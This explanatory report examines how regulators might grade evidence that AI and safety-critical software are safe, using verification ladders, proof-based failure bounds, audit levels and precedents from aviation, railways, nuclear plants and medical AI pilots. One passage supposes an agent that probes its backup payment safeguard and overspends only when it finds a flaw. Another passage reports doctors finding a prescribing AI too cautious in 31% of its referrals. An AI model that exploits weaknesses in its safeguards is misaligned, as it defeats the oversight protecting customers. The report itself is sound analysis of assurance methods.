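| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, which allows comparison between systems |
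| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, but starting where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
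| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Level 10 matters less than it seems to, at least for formal proofs, because a proof checker with a few hundred lines of code can confirm a proof that no human could read.

Level 9 of the ladder includes both quantitative bounds and formal proof, whereas the Future of Life Institute puts quantitative bounds one tier below proof. The rankings differ because a Level 9 bound must be sound, meaning that the true probability cannot exceed it as long as the model of the world is right. A proof of perfect behaviour is the special case in which the bound is zero. The rule of three gives a weaker bound, because a system with a failure rate above 3/n will occasionally pass all n tests by luck.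 Such a statistical estimate has no obvious place on the ladder. A regulator that required a "quantitative guarantee" would therefore have to say whether it meant a Level 9 bound or a statistical estimate, and the two could differ in cost by a factor of thousands.

Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. At Level 1, a panel of people judges whether the system seems safe. At Level 2, the specification is in ordinary language and an opaque AI system interprets it. Level 3 is a hand-written formal rule about something limited, such as the $200 cap. Level 4 uses formal logic but leaves the meaning of some human concepts to neural networks. At Level 5, AI writes the specification in parts that people check. Level 6 is a hand-written formal rule for something broad, and Level 7 would capture everything people want in every situation.

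The scale for world models runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no world model, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Level 1 is an opaque, machine-learned simulator. Level 2 is a set of learned causal models that people can test against accepted science, and Level 3 consists of causal models that experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model proved to be faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

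A developer can rank high on one ladder and low on another. The cap proof reaches Level 9 for verification and comes close to Level 5 for its world model, but its specification is only at Level 3. A panel that reviewed the agent's purchases for harm would rank near the bottom of all three ladders, but it might catch the recalled heater.

Even a strong proof can give weak assurance if it relies on a weak world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calculates that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will actually meet its specification. If ε is one in 100,000 and a robot takes 10,000 steps, the proof supports a probability of only about 90%. By the rule of three, justifying that value of ε would take 300,000 observed steps in which the model was never wrong, so the assurance still depends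 on testing the world model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this kind of objection by arguing that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't make them easier to check.

### Turning a proof into a number

A regulator may want to know how likely an accident is, but a proof does not give a probability. Bev Littlewood suggested a way to get a probability from a proof and developed it with John Rushby. They ask how likely a program is to be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure however long it runs.

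A program can have a valid proof and still be imperfect. Suppose the shopping company's engineers had proved only that the running total never passes $200. The faulty program that accepted a request for minus $150 would have met that specification, and the proof would have been valid, but a customer could still have lost $350. A proof is therefore evidence of perfection, and assessors have to decide how good that evidence is.

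Rushby derives the formula in a few lines. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so its chance of failing is the chance that it is perfect times its failure rate if perfect, plus the chance that it is imperfect times its failure rate if imperfect. A perfect program never fails, so the first part is zero. What remains is:

chance of failure = chance of imperfection × failure rate if imperfect

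Suppose assessors read the cap proof, check its assumptions, and estimate a one in 1,000 chance that the payment program has any flaw. They also judge that a flawed version would let a customer overspend on at most one day in 1,000. The chance of overspending on a given day is then at most one in a million. If they could not estimate how often a flawed version would fail, they could assume it failed every day, which would raise the limit on the daily chance to one in 1,000.

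With 100,000 customers, a one-in-a-million daily chance of overspending per household means that one household overspends every ten days on average. But because every customer uses the same program, there is a 99.9% chance that no household ever overspends and a 0.1% chance that about 100 do so every day. A regulator that cared mainly about disasters would want to see both the 0.1% and the 100, because the average doesn't show how bad the unlucky case would be.

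The idea is most useful when a simple safeguard backs up a complicated system. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) start from the example of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that any flaw in the simple system will make it fail whenever the complicated one does. The plant is then in danger only if the complicated system fails and the simple one is imperfect.

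They show that assessors who know these two probabilities can multiply them, because a flaw in the simple system is permanent and gives no information about whether the complicated system will fail on a particular occasion. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be a mistake, because a difficult input can defeat both systems at once.

In their example, the complicated system fails one time in 1,000 and the simple one has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires, for a total of two in 100,000. If both numbers improved to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Past a certain point, better proofs hardly reduce the risk, because the remaining risk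 comes from mistakes about what to prove.

The same calculation could describe an AI agent with a payment program behind it, but only if the agent does not react to flaws in the program. Unlike reactor software, a capable agent might look for weaknesses in its backup and start overspending only when it found one. Its good record with a sound payment program would then not show how it would behave with a flawed one, and the assessors could no longer multiply the probabilities. In the reactor example, their limit would go from one in 100,000 back up to one in 100, before they added anything for shared mistakes.

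It is also hard to estimate the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 as credible for carefully checked software, but admit that nobody has any experience of assessing them. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how much experience it might take. Assessors who start with no opinion about a method and see it succeed n times out of n should put the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2). After 20 flawless programs, that is about 4.5%. Getting down to one in 10,000 would take nearly 10,000 flawless programs. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was even recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

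Assessors can at least be open about their doubts. Littlewood and Rushby summarise a result by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that the complicated system fails less than one time in 10,000, and 90% confident that the simple one has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, they can be 85% confident that the combination fails less than one time in 100 million.

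### Grading the auditor

All these methods assume that the evidence is honest and concerns the system the company actually uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels that address this assumption. The levels depend mainly on how long outside auditors spend with a company and how much they can see.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss |
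|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; they can query the model and see a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, plus logs and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
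| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and, typically, several audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

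As with the European Union's cybersecurity certificates, a high level does not mean the company is safe. The scheme also gives almost no weight to formal proof. Formal verification appears at AAL-4, where it applies to the software that keeps the auditors' records, not to the AI model.

A company could therefore have a Level 9 proof and only an AAL-1 audit. The proof might concern last month's version of the payment program, or the company might run another agent internally with no payment program. A proof checker would not detect either problem. Auditors at AAL-2 would check that the model they had examined was the one in use, and those at AAL-3 could examine any of the company's systems. But even auditors with complete access for years might have only ordinary tests to examine.

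### Can there be a single order?

Evidence is fairly easy to rank when the claim stays the same. If the claim is that the payment program never sends more than $200 in a day, a proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those in the 3,000 simulated days. The proof is therefore stronger evidence than the tests, provided both rest on the same assumptions. The verifier ladder ranks evidence in this way, with the specification and the world model held fixed.

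Tests and proofs usually support different claims. Suppose the company ran 3,000 trials of the whole product and watched every account the customer owned. Those trials would cover the agent, the payment program, the bank and the card saved in the browser, but only on ordinary days. The proof is limited to the payment program, where it holds every day, even when a scammer has taken over the agent. A regulator should therefore prefer the trials if the worry is the saved card, and the proof if it is a scammer attacking the payment program.

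The trials and the proof could be ranked together by converting both into limits on the probability of one harm, such as a customer losing more than $200 in a day. The 3,000 clean trials put that limit at about one in 1,000. The proof might reduce the payment program's share of the risk to one in a million, but if the trials are the only evidence about the saved card, the overall limit stays at about one in 1,000. If the company then stopped the agent from using the browser's saved cards, the same proof would be much more valuable. A fixed ranking cannot reflect this, because the value of a proof depends on what else protects the customer.

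Even for a single harm, evidence can differ both in the limit it supports on the failure rate and in how much confidence it gives in that limit. Being 99% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 is not obviously better or worse than being 70% confident that it is below one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence that a program is perfect, and do not directly support any particular failure rate above zero. In their view, safety standards that tie such practices to a failure rate confuse how low the rate is with how confident anyone can be in it.

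Safety evidence forms a partial order. One body of evidence is stronger than another if it supports all the same claims with at least as much confidence and relies on no extra assumptions. Often, neither of two bodies of evidence is stronger in this sense. A regulator can still rank the evidence for each claim, but it has to decide on the claims first. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly recommended making claims explicit because no system can be dependable in every respect.

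The Future of Life Institute's tiers change both the claim and the required evidence between RT2 and RT3. RT2 requires a low risk of major harm, while RT3 requires a proof that the system has certain properties. A system could have all those properties and still be likely to cause a major harm that none of them covers. Its developer would then meet RT3's formal requirement but fail RT2's requirement, even though RT3 is supposed to be stricter. Aguirre's version avoids this because its RT3 keeps the limit on the risk of major harm.

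## How do other safety rules grade the evidence they demand?

Older safety rules mostly keep the claim the same and vary the evidence they require. For software in aircraft, factories and trains, the claim is that the program does what its requirements specify, and developers must provide stronger evidence for it where a failure would do more harm.

### Aviation software

RTCA, an American standards body, issued DO-178C, the current standard for airliner software, in late 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, officially recognizes the standard in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

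Before applying DO-178C, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst consequence sets the level of the software behind that function. Software that moves the control surfaces would be at Level A, and software that plays films on the seat backs would normally be at Level E. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the number of objectives at each level.

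| Level | Effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | Can exceed one in 100,000 | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the code matches the design. According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, an independent check is done by someone who did not produce the item.

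Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, one of which concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low, slow and has its wheels up. At Level C the tests must run every statement, so one test that sets off the warning is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. At Level A the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests. The other extra objective is to check any machine code added by the compiler that cannot be traced to the source code.

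The rates in the table apply to failures of the aircraft's functions. For software, the standard requires careful work because no feasible amount of testing could show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Meeting Level A does not show this either. The assigned level can also be wrong if engineers misjudge the consequences of a failure, as Boeing did for the flight-control software of the 737 MAX.

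The DO-333 supplement lets developers meet some objectives by proof instead of testing. Joyce (2011) explained in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that it applies only where formal results replace some of the tests, and that the outcome must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

Testers who measure which parts of a program their tests have run sometimes find code that no test reaches because no requirement called for it. A proof that the program meets its requirements might not reveal that code, so DO-333 adds four objectives for developers who replace unit tests, which are tests of a program's small parts, with proof. The verification must cover each requirement in full, the set of requirements must be complete, data must not flow where nobody intended, and no unexplained code may remain. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus and Dassault Aviation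 have shown that combining proof with human review can meet these objectives. A proof covers only its specification. Checking that the requirements are complete partly addresses this problem, but it relies on people noticing what is missing.

Developers still test the assembled program. Military Embedded Systems describes this process for SPARK, a programming language in which engineers write each part's specification into the code as a "contract". They run the integration tests once with the contracts on and once with them off. If the outputs match, they can be fairly confident that the contracts have not changed how the compiler handles the rest of the code.

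*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault found formal verification a cost-effective alternative to testing. Employees of both companies and of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, helped write the article. Airbus, for example, uses formal tools to calculate the longest time a program could take to run. Tests are bad at finding this maximum because the slowest case may never come up.

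A developer that uses proof gets the same approval as one that uses tests, so the main reward for using proof is any money the developer saves. NASA expected companies to need more guidance than DO-333 contained. Its *DO-333 Case Studies* came out of a study it commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012.

### Factories and chemical plants

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as one that closes a valve before a tank overflows. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers choose a level by estimating how much risk the safety system must remove. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without the system, and the plant can tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The system must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it. That is SIL 3 on the scale in Green Hills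 Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ*.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 100 to one in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | One in 1,000 to one in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | One in 10,000 to one in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures are for systems that a plant needs once a year or less. For systems that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The two scales roughly agree. A system that acts once a year and fails one time in 10,000 will fail about once in 88 million hours, and the hourly scale limits SIL 4 systems to one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

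Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware by measuring how often a valve sticks or a relay wears out. Software does not wear out, so its SIL determines how rigorously the company must develop it. The standard lists development methods in tables, with how strongly it recommends each one at each level. *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, an old lecture slide, records that the draft standard "highly recommends" formal proofs for software modules at SIL 4. The published version still highly recommends formal methods for the most critical software. A developer can leave out a highly recommended method if it explains why and its assessor agrees.

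A company can also arguably use "formal methods" without proving that its program is safe. For example, it might design the program as a set of diagrams and buy a tool that translates them into code. This arguably counts as a formal method because the diagrams and the code are both precise languages. An AI rule that required formal methods without naming the property to prove would have the same weakness.

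### Paris Metro Line 14

A related standard for European railways, EN 50128, includes formal methods among its techniques for specifying and checking software. The best-known use of these methods in railway software came before the standard's first edition in 2001.

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, had already tried adding formal methods late in a project. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes the train-control system for the RER A suburban line. Development of the system began in 1977, and its application software had more than 60,000 lines of code. Before the system entered service, people became worried about the software's safety, and the remedy was to write a formal model of the existing code.

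Engineers used the B method for Line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. In this method, they prove the software correct as they build it. They begin with a short, abstract model and the properties it must always keep, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the model into ordinary code. At each step, the tool lists the proofs needed to show that the new version still behaves as the previous one required.

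The models for Line 14 ran to more than 110,000 lines, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, the tool generated 27,800 statements to prove and proved nearly 92% of them automatically. People had to guide the proofs of the remaining 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months at about 16 proofs per working day, not including the time spent writing the models.

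CLEARSY, which makes and sells the B tool, says nobody found a bug in the software after the engineers finished the proofs, whether during validation, on-site testing or the years of service that followed. Its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes a slightly more cautious RATP manager, who said in April 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY says the software still controls the line, which RATP has since extended.

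The engineers proved only the properties that mattered for safety. A train that stopped in a tunnel for an hour for no reason would not have violated them. That was sensible for a railway, where stopping is nearly always safe, but it is harder to copy for a system with no obvious safe state.

None of these three standards makes proof compulsory, even at the top level, unlike the Common Criteria for security products.

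### Driverless cars in California

California's rules for driverless cars let a company do more as its evidence accumulates. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the latest version of the rules on April 28. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the two test phases together require 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one, of which only 200,000 must be driven in California.

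These distances are long enough to reveal common faults but too short to provide much evidence about deaths. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three would put its rate of serious crashes below about one in 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case that covers the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, and that case has to provide most of the argument about rare accidents.

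Manufacturers must now report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. Hard braking is much more common than collisions, so the department should see signs of trouble sooner. It can then limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather, which is usually easier to justify than a complete ban.

The permit also depends on the conditions in which the company gathered its evidence. Covington says seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Each triggers further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. A company that wanted to start driving on Sundays might have to collect new evidence first. Covington warns manufacturers to allow time for this when they plan technical changes. The extra work could discourage some useful changes.

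### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne. The state's earlier pilots only renewed prescriptions that a doctor had written. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
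|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires that the system never miss a "hard stop". Hard stops are fixed rules that make the system refuse a patient or pass the case to a person, for example if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The rules are simple enough that Nolla could probably prove the program always follows them, although the proof would have to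 assume that patients tell the truth.

Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If the physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The state can accept this uncertainty because Nolla's system is allowed to prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. The low risk may also explain why Nolla's target is lower than Legion Health's 98%, since an unsuitable acne cream is easier to correct than an unsuitable antidepressant. The target is lower even though Utah regards starting a treatment as a greater responsibility than renewing one.

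Nolla can also lose permission. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event immediately sends every prescription back to a physician for approval. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission lasts 12 months from the day the app becomes available, and the state can extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time. Good evidence does not protect Nolla from lawsuits the way certification would have under California's SB 813. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

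Nolla has published no results yet, but Doctronic, which runs one of the renewal pilots, has. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

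A company with a 95% target would fail on the 91% figure and pass on the 97% figure. The higher figure is also biased upwards, because the additional physician saw only cases that a colleague had questioned and so could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. Nolla's opening stage avoids this problem if the state counts a prescription as agreed only when both physicians approve it.

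Doctronic's system referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it was too cautious in 31% of them. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians checked, so some of the evidence would no longer apply. After seven months Doctronic was still in its initial phase, with doctors reviewing every renewal. The state has begun an independent review, since the figures so far come from the company's own physicians.

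### Do higher levels bring fewer failures?

There is little evidence that software at a higher level fails less often. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) reports that the committee revising DO-178 decided to do so "without raising the bar", because the earlier version had struck an appropriate balance between effort and confidence. The safety of modern airliners supports the judgement of these experienced people, but neither shows what each level contributes.

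From the standard's Level B to Level A, the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100, while the developer must meet two more objectives and carry out 12 more independent checks. From Level C to Level B, the rate falls by the same factor, but the developer must meet seven more objectives and carry out 13 more independent checks. It is very unlikely that each set of added requirements makes software exactly 100 times more reliable.

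Comparing the failure records of software at different levels would not fairly test whether higher levels reduce failures. Critical functions usually get better engineers, backup systems and more attention from regulators, any of which could reduce failures. Minor software might also look better than it is because nobody investigates when a reading light fails. A fair test would have several teams develop the same program to different levels and then count the faults. That would be expensive, and faults at the top level might be so rare that the researchers found none.

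Line 14 gives better evidence that proof works than exists for any of these levels. Testers normally find many bugs in 86,000 lines of new code, so finding none suggests that the proofs had already removed them. But this is a single project by a skilled team, and most of the figures come from people who promote or sell the method. Nobody built a second version without proofs for comparison.

Rules that widen permission in stages could produce better data, because regulators can compare a system's record before and after they loosen supervision. Doctronic's results so far can't show whether lighter supervision would be safe, because they come from a period when doctors could correct every mistake before it reached a patient.

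### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network that recognises runways might consist of a few hundred lines of arithmetic code and millions of numbers learned from pictures. A handful of tests could run every line of the code and reveal almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway in fog. Engineers also can't trace the value of any single number to a requirement.

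In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data (Aviacionaldia, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). The proposal allows "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

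EASA's approach requires developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning component must work. For the runway network, these would include the weather, light and angle of approach. Developers must then show that the training data represents those conditions and that the network performs well enough across them. This is much closer to the statistical evidence for a driverless car than to the line-by-line checks of DO-178C. It also has the familiar weakness that a condition nobody thought to include will be missing from both the training data and the tests.

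EASA sorts AI systems into levels too, but its levels describe how much people are involved. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system works with one. At Level 3, the person may be supervising from far away or may be absent. The levels don't measure how much harm a system could do or how strong the evidence for it is. For example, a Level 1 system that gave a pilot the wrong altitude could cause a crash.

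The 2025 proposal stops at Level 2. EASA has published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and adds Level 3, which includes the systems with the least human supervision, where strong evidence would matter most. EASA (2026) still described that guidance as a proposed issue when it presented its plans to Asian and Pacific aviation regulators in September.

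## What happened when governments demanded formal proof?

Standards for aircraft, factories and railways leave developers some choice about whether to use proof. But in the 1980s and early 1990s, the US military, Canada's nuclear regulator and the British Ministry of Defence demanded mathematical verification for some critical systems. The British ministry also designed a microprocessor, VIPER, that companies advertised as proved correct.

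The sociologist Donald MacKenzie covers much of this period in his history *Mechanizing Proof*. According to the review in American Scientist, a recurring question in the book is whether a proof is an exercise in logic or a social process by which people agree on what is true. A regulator faces that question in practice, because someone must decide whether a document counts as a proof before a permit is granted.

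### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once, and the US military worried about machines that held top-secret files while some of their users had lower clearances. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 Air Force study which concluded that no existing system could safely serve users with different clearances at once, and that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had always succeeded. Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned the study, thought patching the holes was futile, because if a system survived an attack, the attackers might just have lacked skill or imagination.

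Schell wanted a security kernel, a small program that would check every request for a file. An early demonstration version had about 1,000 instructions. He also wanted a mathematical definition of security, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied at the Mitre Corporation. In their model, a program may not read files above its clearance, and a program that can read secret files may not write to less secret ones. The second rule prevents a program that does a useful job from quietly copying secrets to where a spy can read them. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts secure and follows the rules at every step. The proof of the shopping agent's $200 cap works the same way.

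In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel built like this would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. But real systems couldn't follow the rules strictly. A program that manages printing has to handle top-secret documents and also send unclassified ones to ordinary printers, which the second rule forbids. Engineers had to exempt such programs and show separately that each one was trustworthy.

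Secrets could also leak in ways the model did not cover. Suppose a top-secret program repeatedly opens and closes an unclassified file. Nobody else can write to the file while it is open, so a spy's program can repeatedly try to write to it and decode the pattern of refusals like Morse code. Neither program has broken a rule, because the top-secret program never wrote anything. Security engineers call this a covert channel.

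Early attempts at proof went slowly. SRI International, a research institute, began work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification. By 1980 SRI itself suggested in a report that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35% to 40% of a kernel but never finished. In late 1976 the Defense Department awarded a contract for a secure network called Autodin II. It had not adequately defined the formal specification and verification it required, and a court fight followed over the meaning of "formal specification". The network eventually got its security certification, but it was two and a half years late, and the department cancelled it in 1982.

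The department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, in August 1983. According to the *Trusted Product Evaluation Questionnaire*, the department made the book a military standard in December 1985 with a few changes. The book sorted products into classes.

| Class | What the product needed, in outline |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product had failed to reach a higher class |
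| C1 and C2 | Users log in and control who can see their files; C2 also records what each user does |
| B1, B2 and B3 | The system itself enforces secrecy labels, with increasingly strict rules for its design and testing |
| A1 | The same features as B3, plus a formal specification and verification of the design |

An A1 product had no functions beyond those of a B3 product, but its developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove that it was consistent. The developer also had to write a formal specification of the kernel's design, show that it matched the model, and search for covert channels. The standard required formal proof that the specification matched the model only where suitable tools existed. Developers could use informal arguments to show that the code matched the specification, so a programming mistake could survive if the reviewers missed it. Developers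 also had to control changes more strictly and deliver copies of the system securely, according to the extract printed by the National Academies.

The classes affected what the military could do with a computer. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explained the minimum class for each environment. The bigger the gap between the most secret data on a machine and the clearance of its least trusted user, the higher the class it needed.

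Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor became the first A1 system in 1985, according to a chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*, a set of reader's notes on *Mechanizing Proof*. Only a handful of other products ever achieved A1. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for A1. The company kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to its network. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before it went on sale.

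MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that the market for secure computers undercut efforts to build highly assured ones. A company had to pay for years of specialised work before it knew how many customers would buy the result, and those customers would get the same features as a B3 system, probably on older hardware. The Bell–LaPadula model also lost its dominance. It dealt with secrecy, whereas a bank may care more about somebody altering a balance than reading it. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, eventually replaced the Orange Book.

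### Darlington nuclear station

Honeywell and Digital could always sell less secure computers, but Ontario Hydro had already paid for the reactors at its Darlington nuclear station and could not run them without a licence.

Darlington was the first Canadian station to leave the decision to shut down a reactor entirely to software. Either of two independent systems could shut down the reactor, and their designers made them different so that they would be less likely to share a mistake. One had 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, an account by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the verification.

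By 1987 the company had written the software and tested it extensively, but the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, still had little confidence in it. Many design documents didn't exist, no agreed standard existed for judging such software, and nobody could quantify the software's reliability. Ontario Hydro had already tried one verification, using a method based on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, but the board found it inadequate. The board then asked for a formal verification using tables, on the advice of David Parnas, a computer scientist it had hired.

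One routine that Kelly reproduces shows how the tables worked. It takes readings from 12 detectors in the reactor, in groups of three, and calculates an average power for each group. A simplified version of its table would look like this.

| Readings from a group of three detectors | Average power the program reports |
|---|---|
| At least one is in range, and the total is within its limits | The total of the readings in range, divided by how many there are and converted to units of power |
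| Anything else | A preset value |

Every possible case must fall into exactly one row of a table. This makes gaps much easier to spot than in ordinary prose or in code that jumps from place to place, as this routine did. One team wrote tables from the existing requirements document, another wrote tables from the code, and a third compared the two sets and proved that they were equivalent. The comparison would have caught code that used the preset value when only one detector was in range, but it would have missed an unsafe preset value, because both sets of tables would have contained it.

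The routine had 34 working lines, and its tables would take about 21 pages. The complete set filled 24 two-inch binders. The engineers did almost all of this by hand. Parnas had written that inspectors needed quiet time to think, with breaks and free evenings and weekends, but Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, taking breaks mostly to buy snacks.

Kelly first puts the cost at about $18 million, and later at more than $30 million. Ontario Hydro agreed to it reluctantly, but Kelly's other figures show why it agreed. Interest on the money borrowed to build the station came to roughly $1.8 million a day, so even the higher figure equalled only about 17 days of interest, and a long delay could have cost far more. According to the chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*, disputes over the software held up licensing between 1986 and 1990.

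Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum record in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* that the board approved the first licence in 1990. But the board also required Ontario Hydro to rewrite the software using a process set out in advance, even though the company had just spent a great deal of money showing that the old software was correct. The board was presumably worried about future changes to a program that took 24 binders to check.

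Kelly says the money bought "no increase in safety", and that the engineers concentrated on whether the code met its requirements while neglecting the compiler, the timing and the underlying system software. His slides mention arguments over whether a coding error affected safety, but don't settle them. Barroca and McDermid were more positive in *Formal Methods: Use and Relevance for the Development of Safety-Critical Systems*. They took reports from projects such as Darlington as evidence that formal methods work, but warned that it is hard to isolate what makes a project succeed. The two judgements may be compatible, because if the software was already nearly correct, checking it would have given the board good grounds for confidence without making the reactor much safer.

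The rewrite went differently because the engineers wrote the tables first. Wassyng and Lawford explain that Ontario Hydro developed its own method from Parnas's ideas about how to document a design. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (2012) describes how engineers used tables for both the requirements and the design, then checked one against the other using a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct proofs. Their model separated the physical quantities in the reactor from the numbers the software receives and sends. Engineers therefore had to write down their assumptions about sensors separately, which makes faulty ones easier to find.

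Much of the cost of the first project, which critics of tabular methods often cite, came from working backwards from finished code that nobody had designed with proof in mind. Ontario Hydro could avoid that cost in the rewrite.

### The VIPER microprocessor

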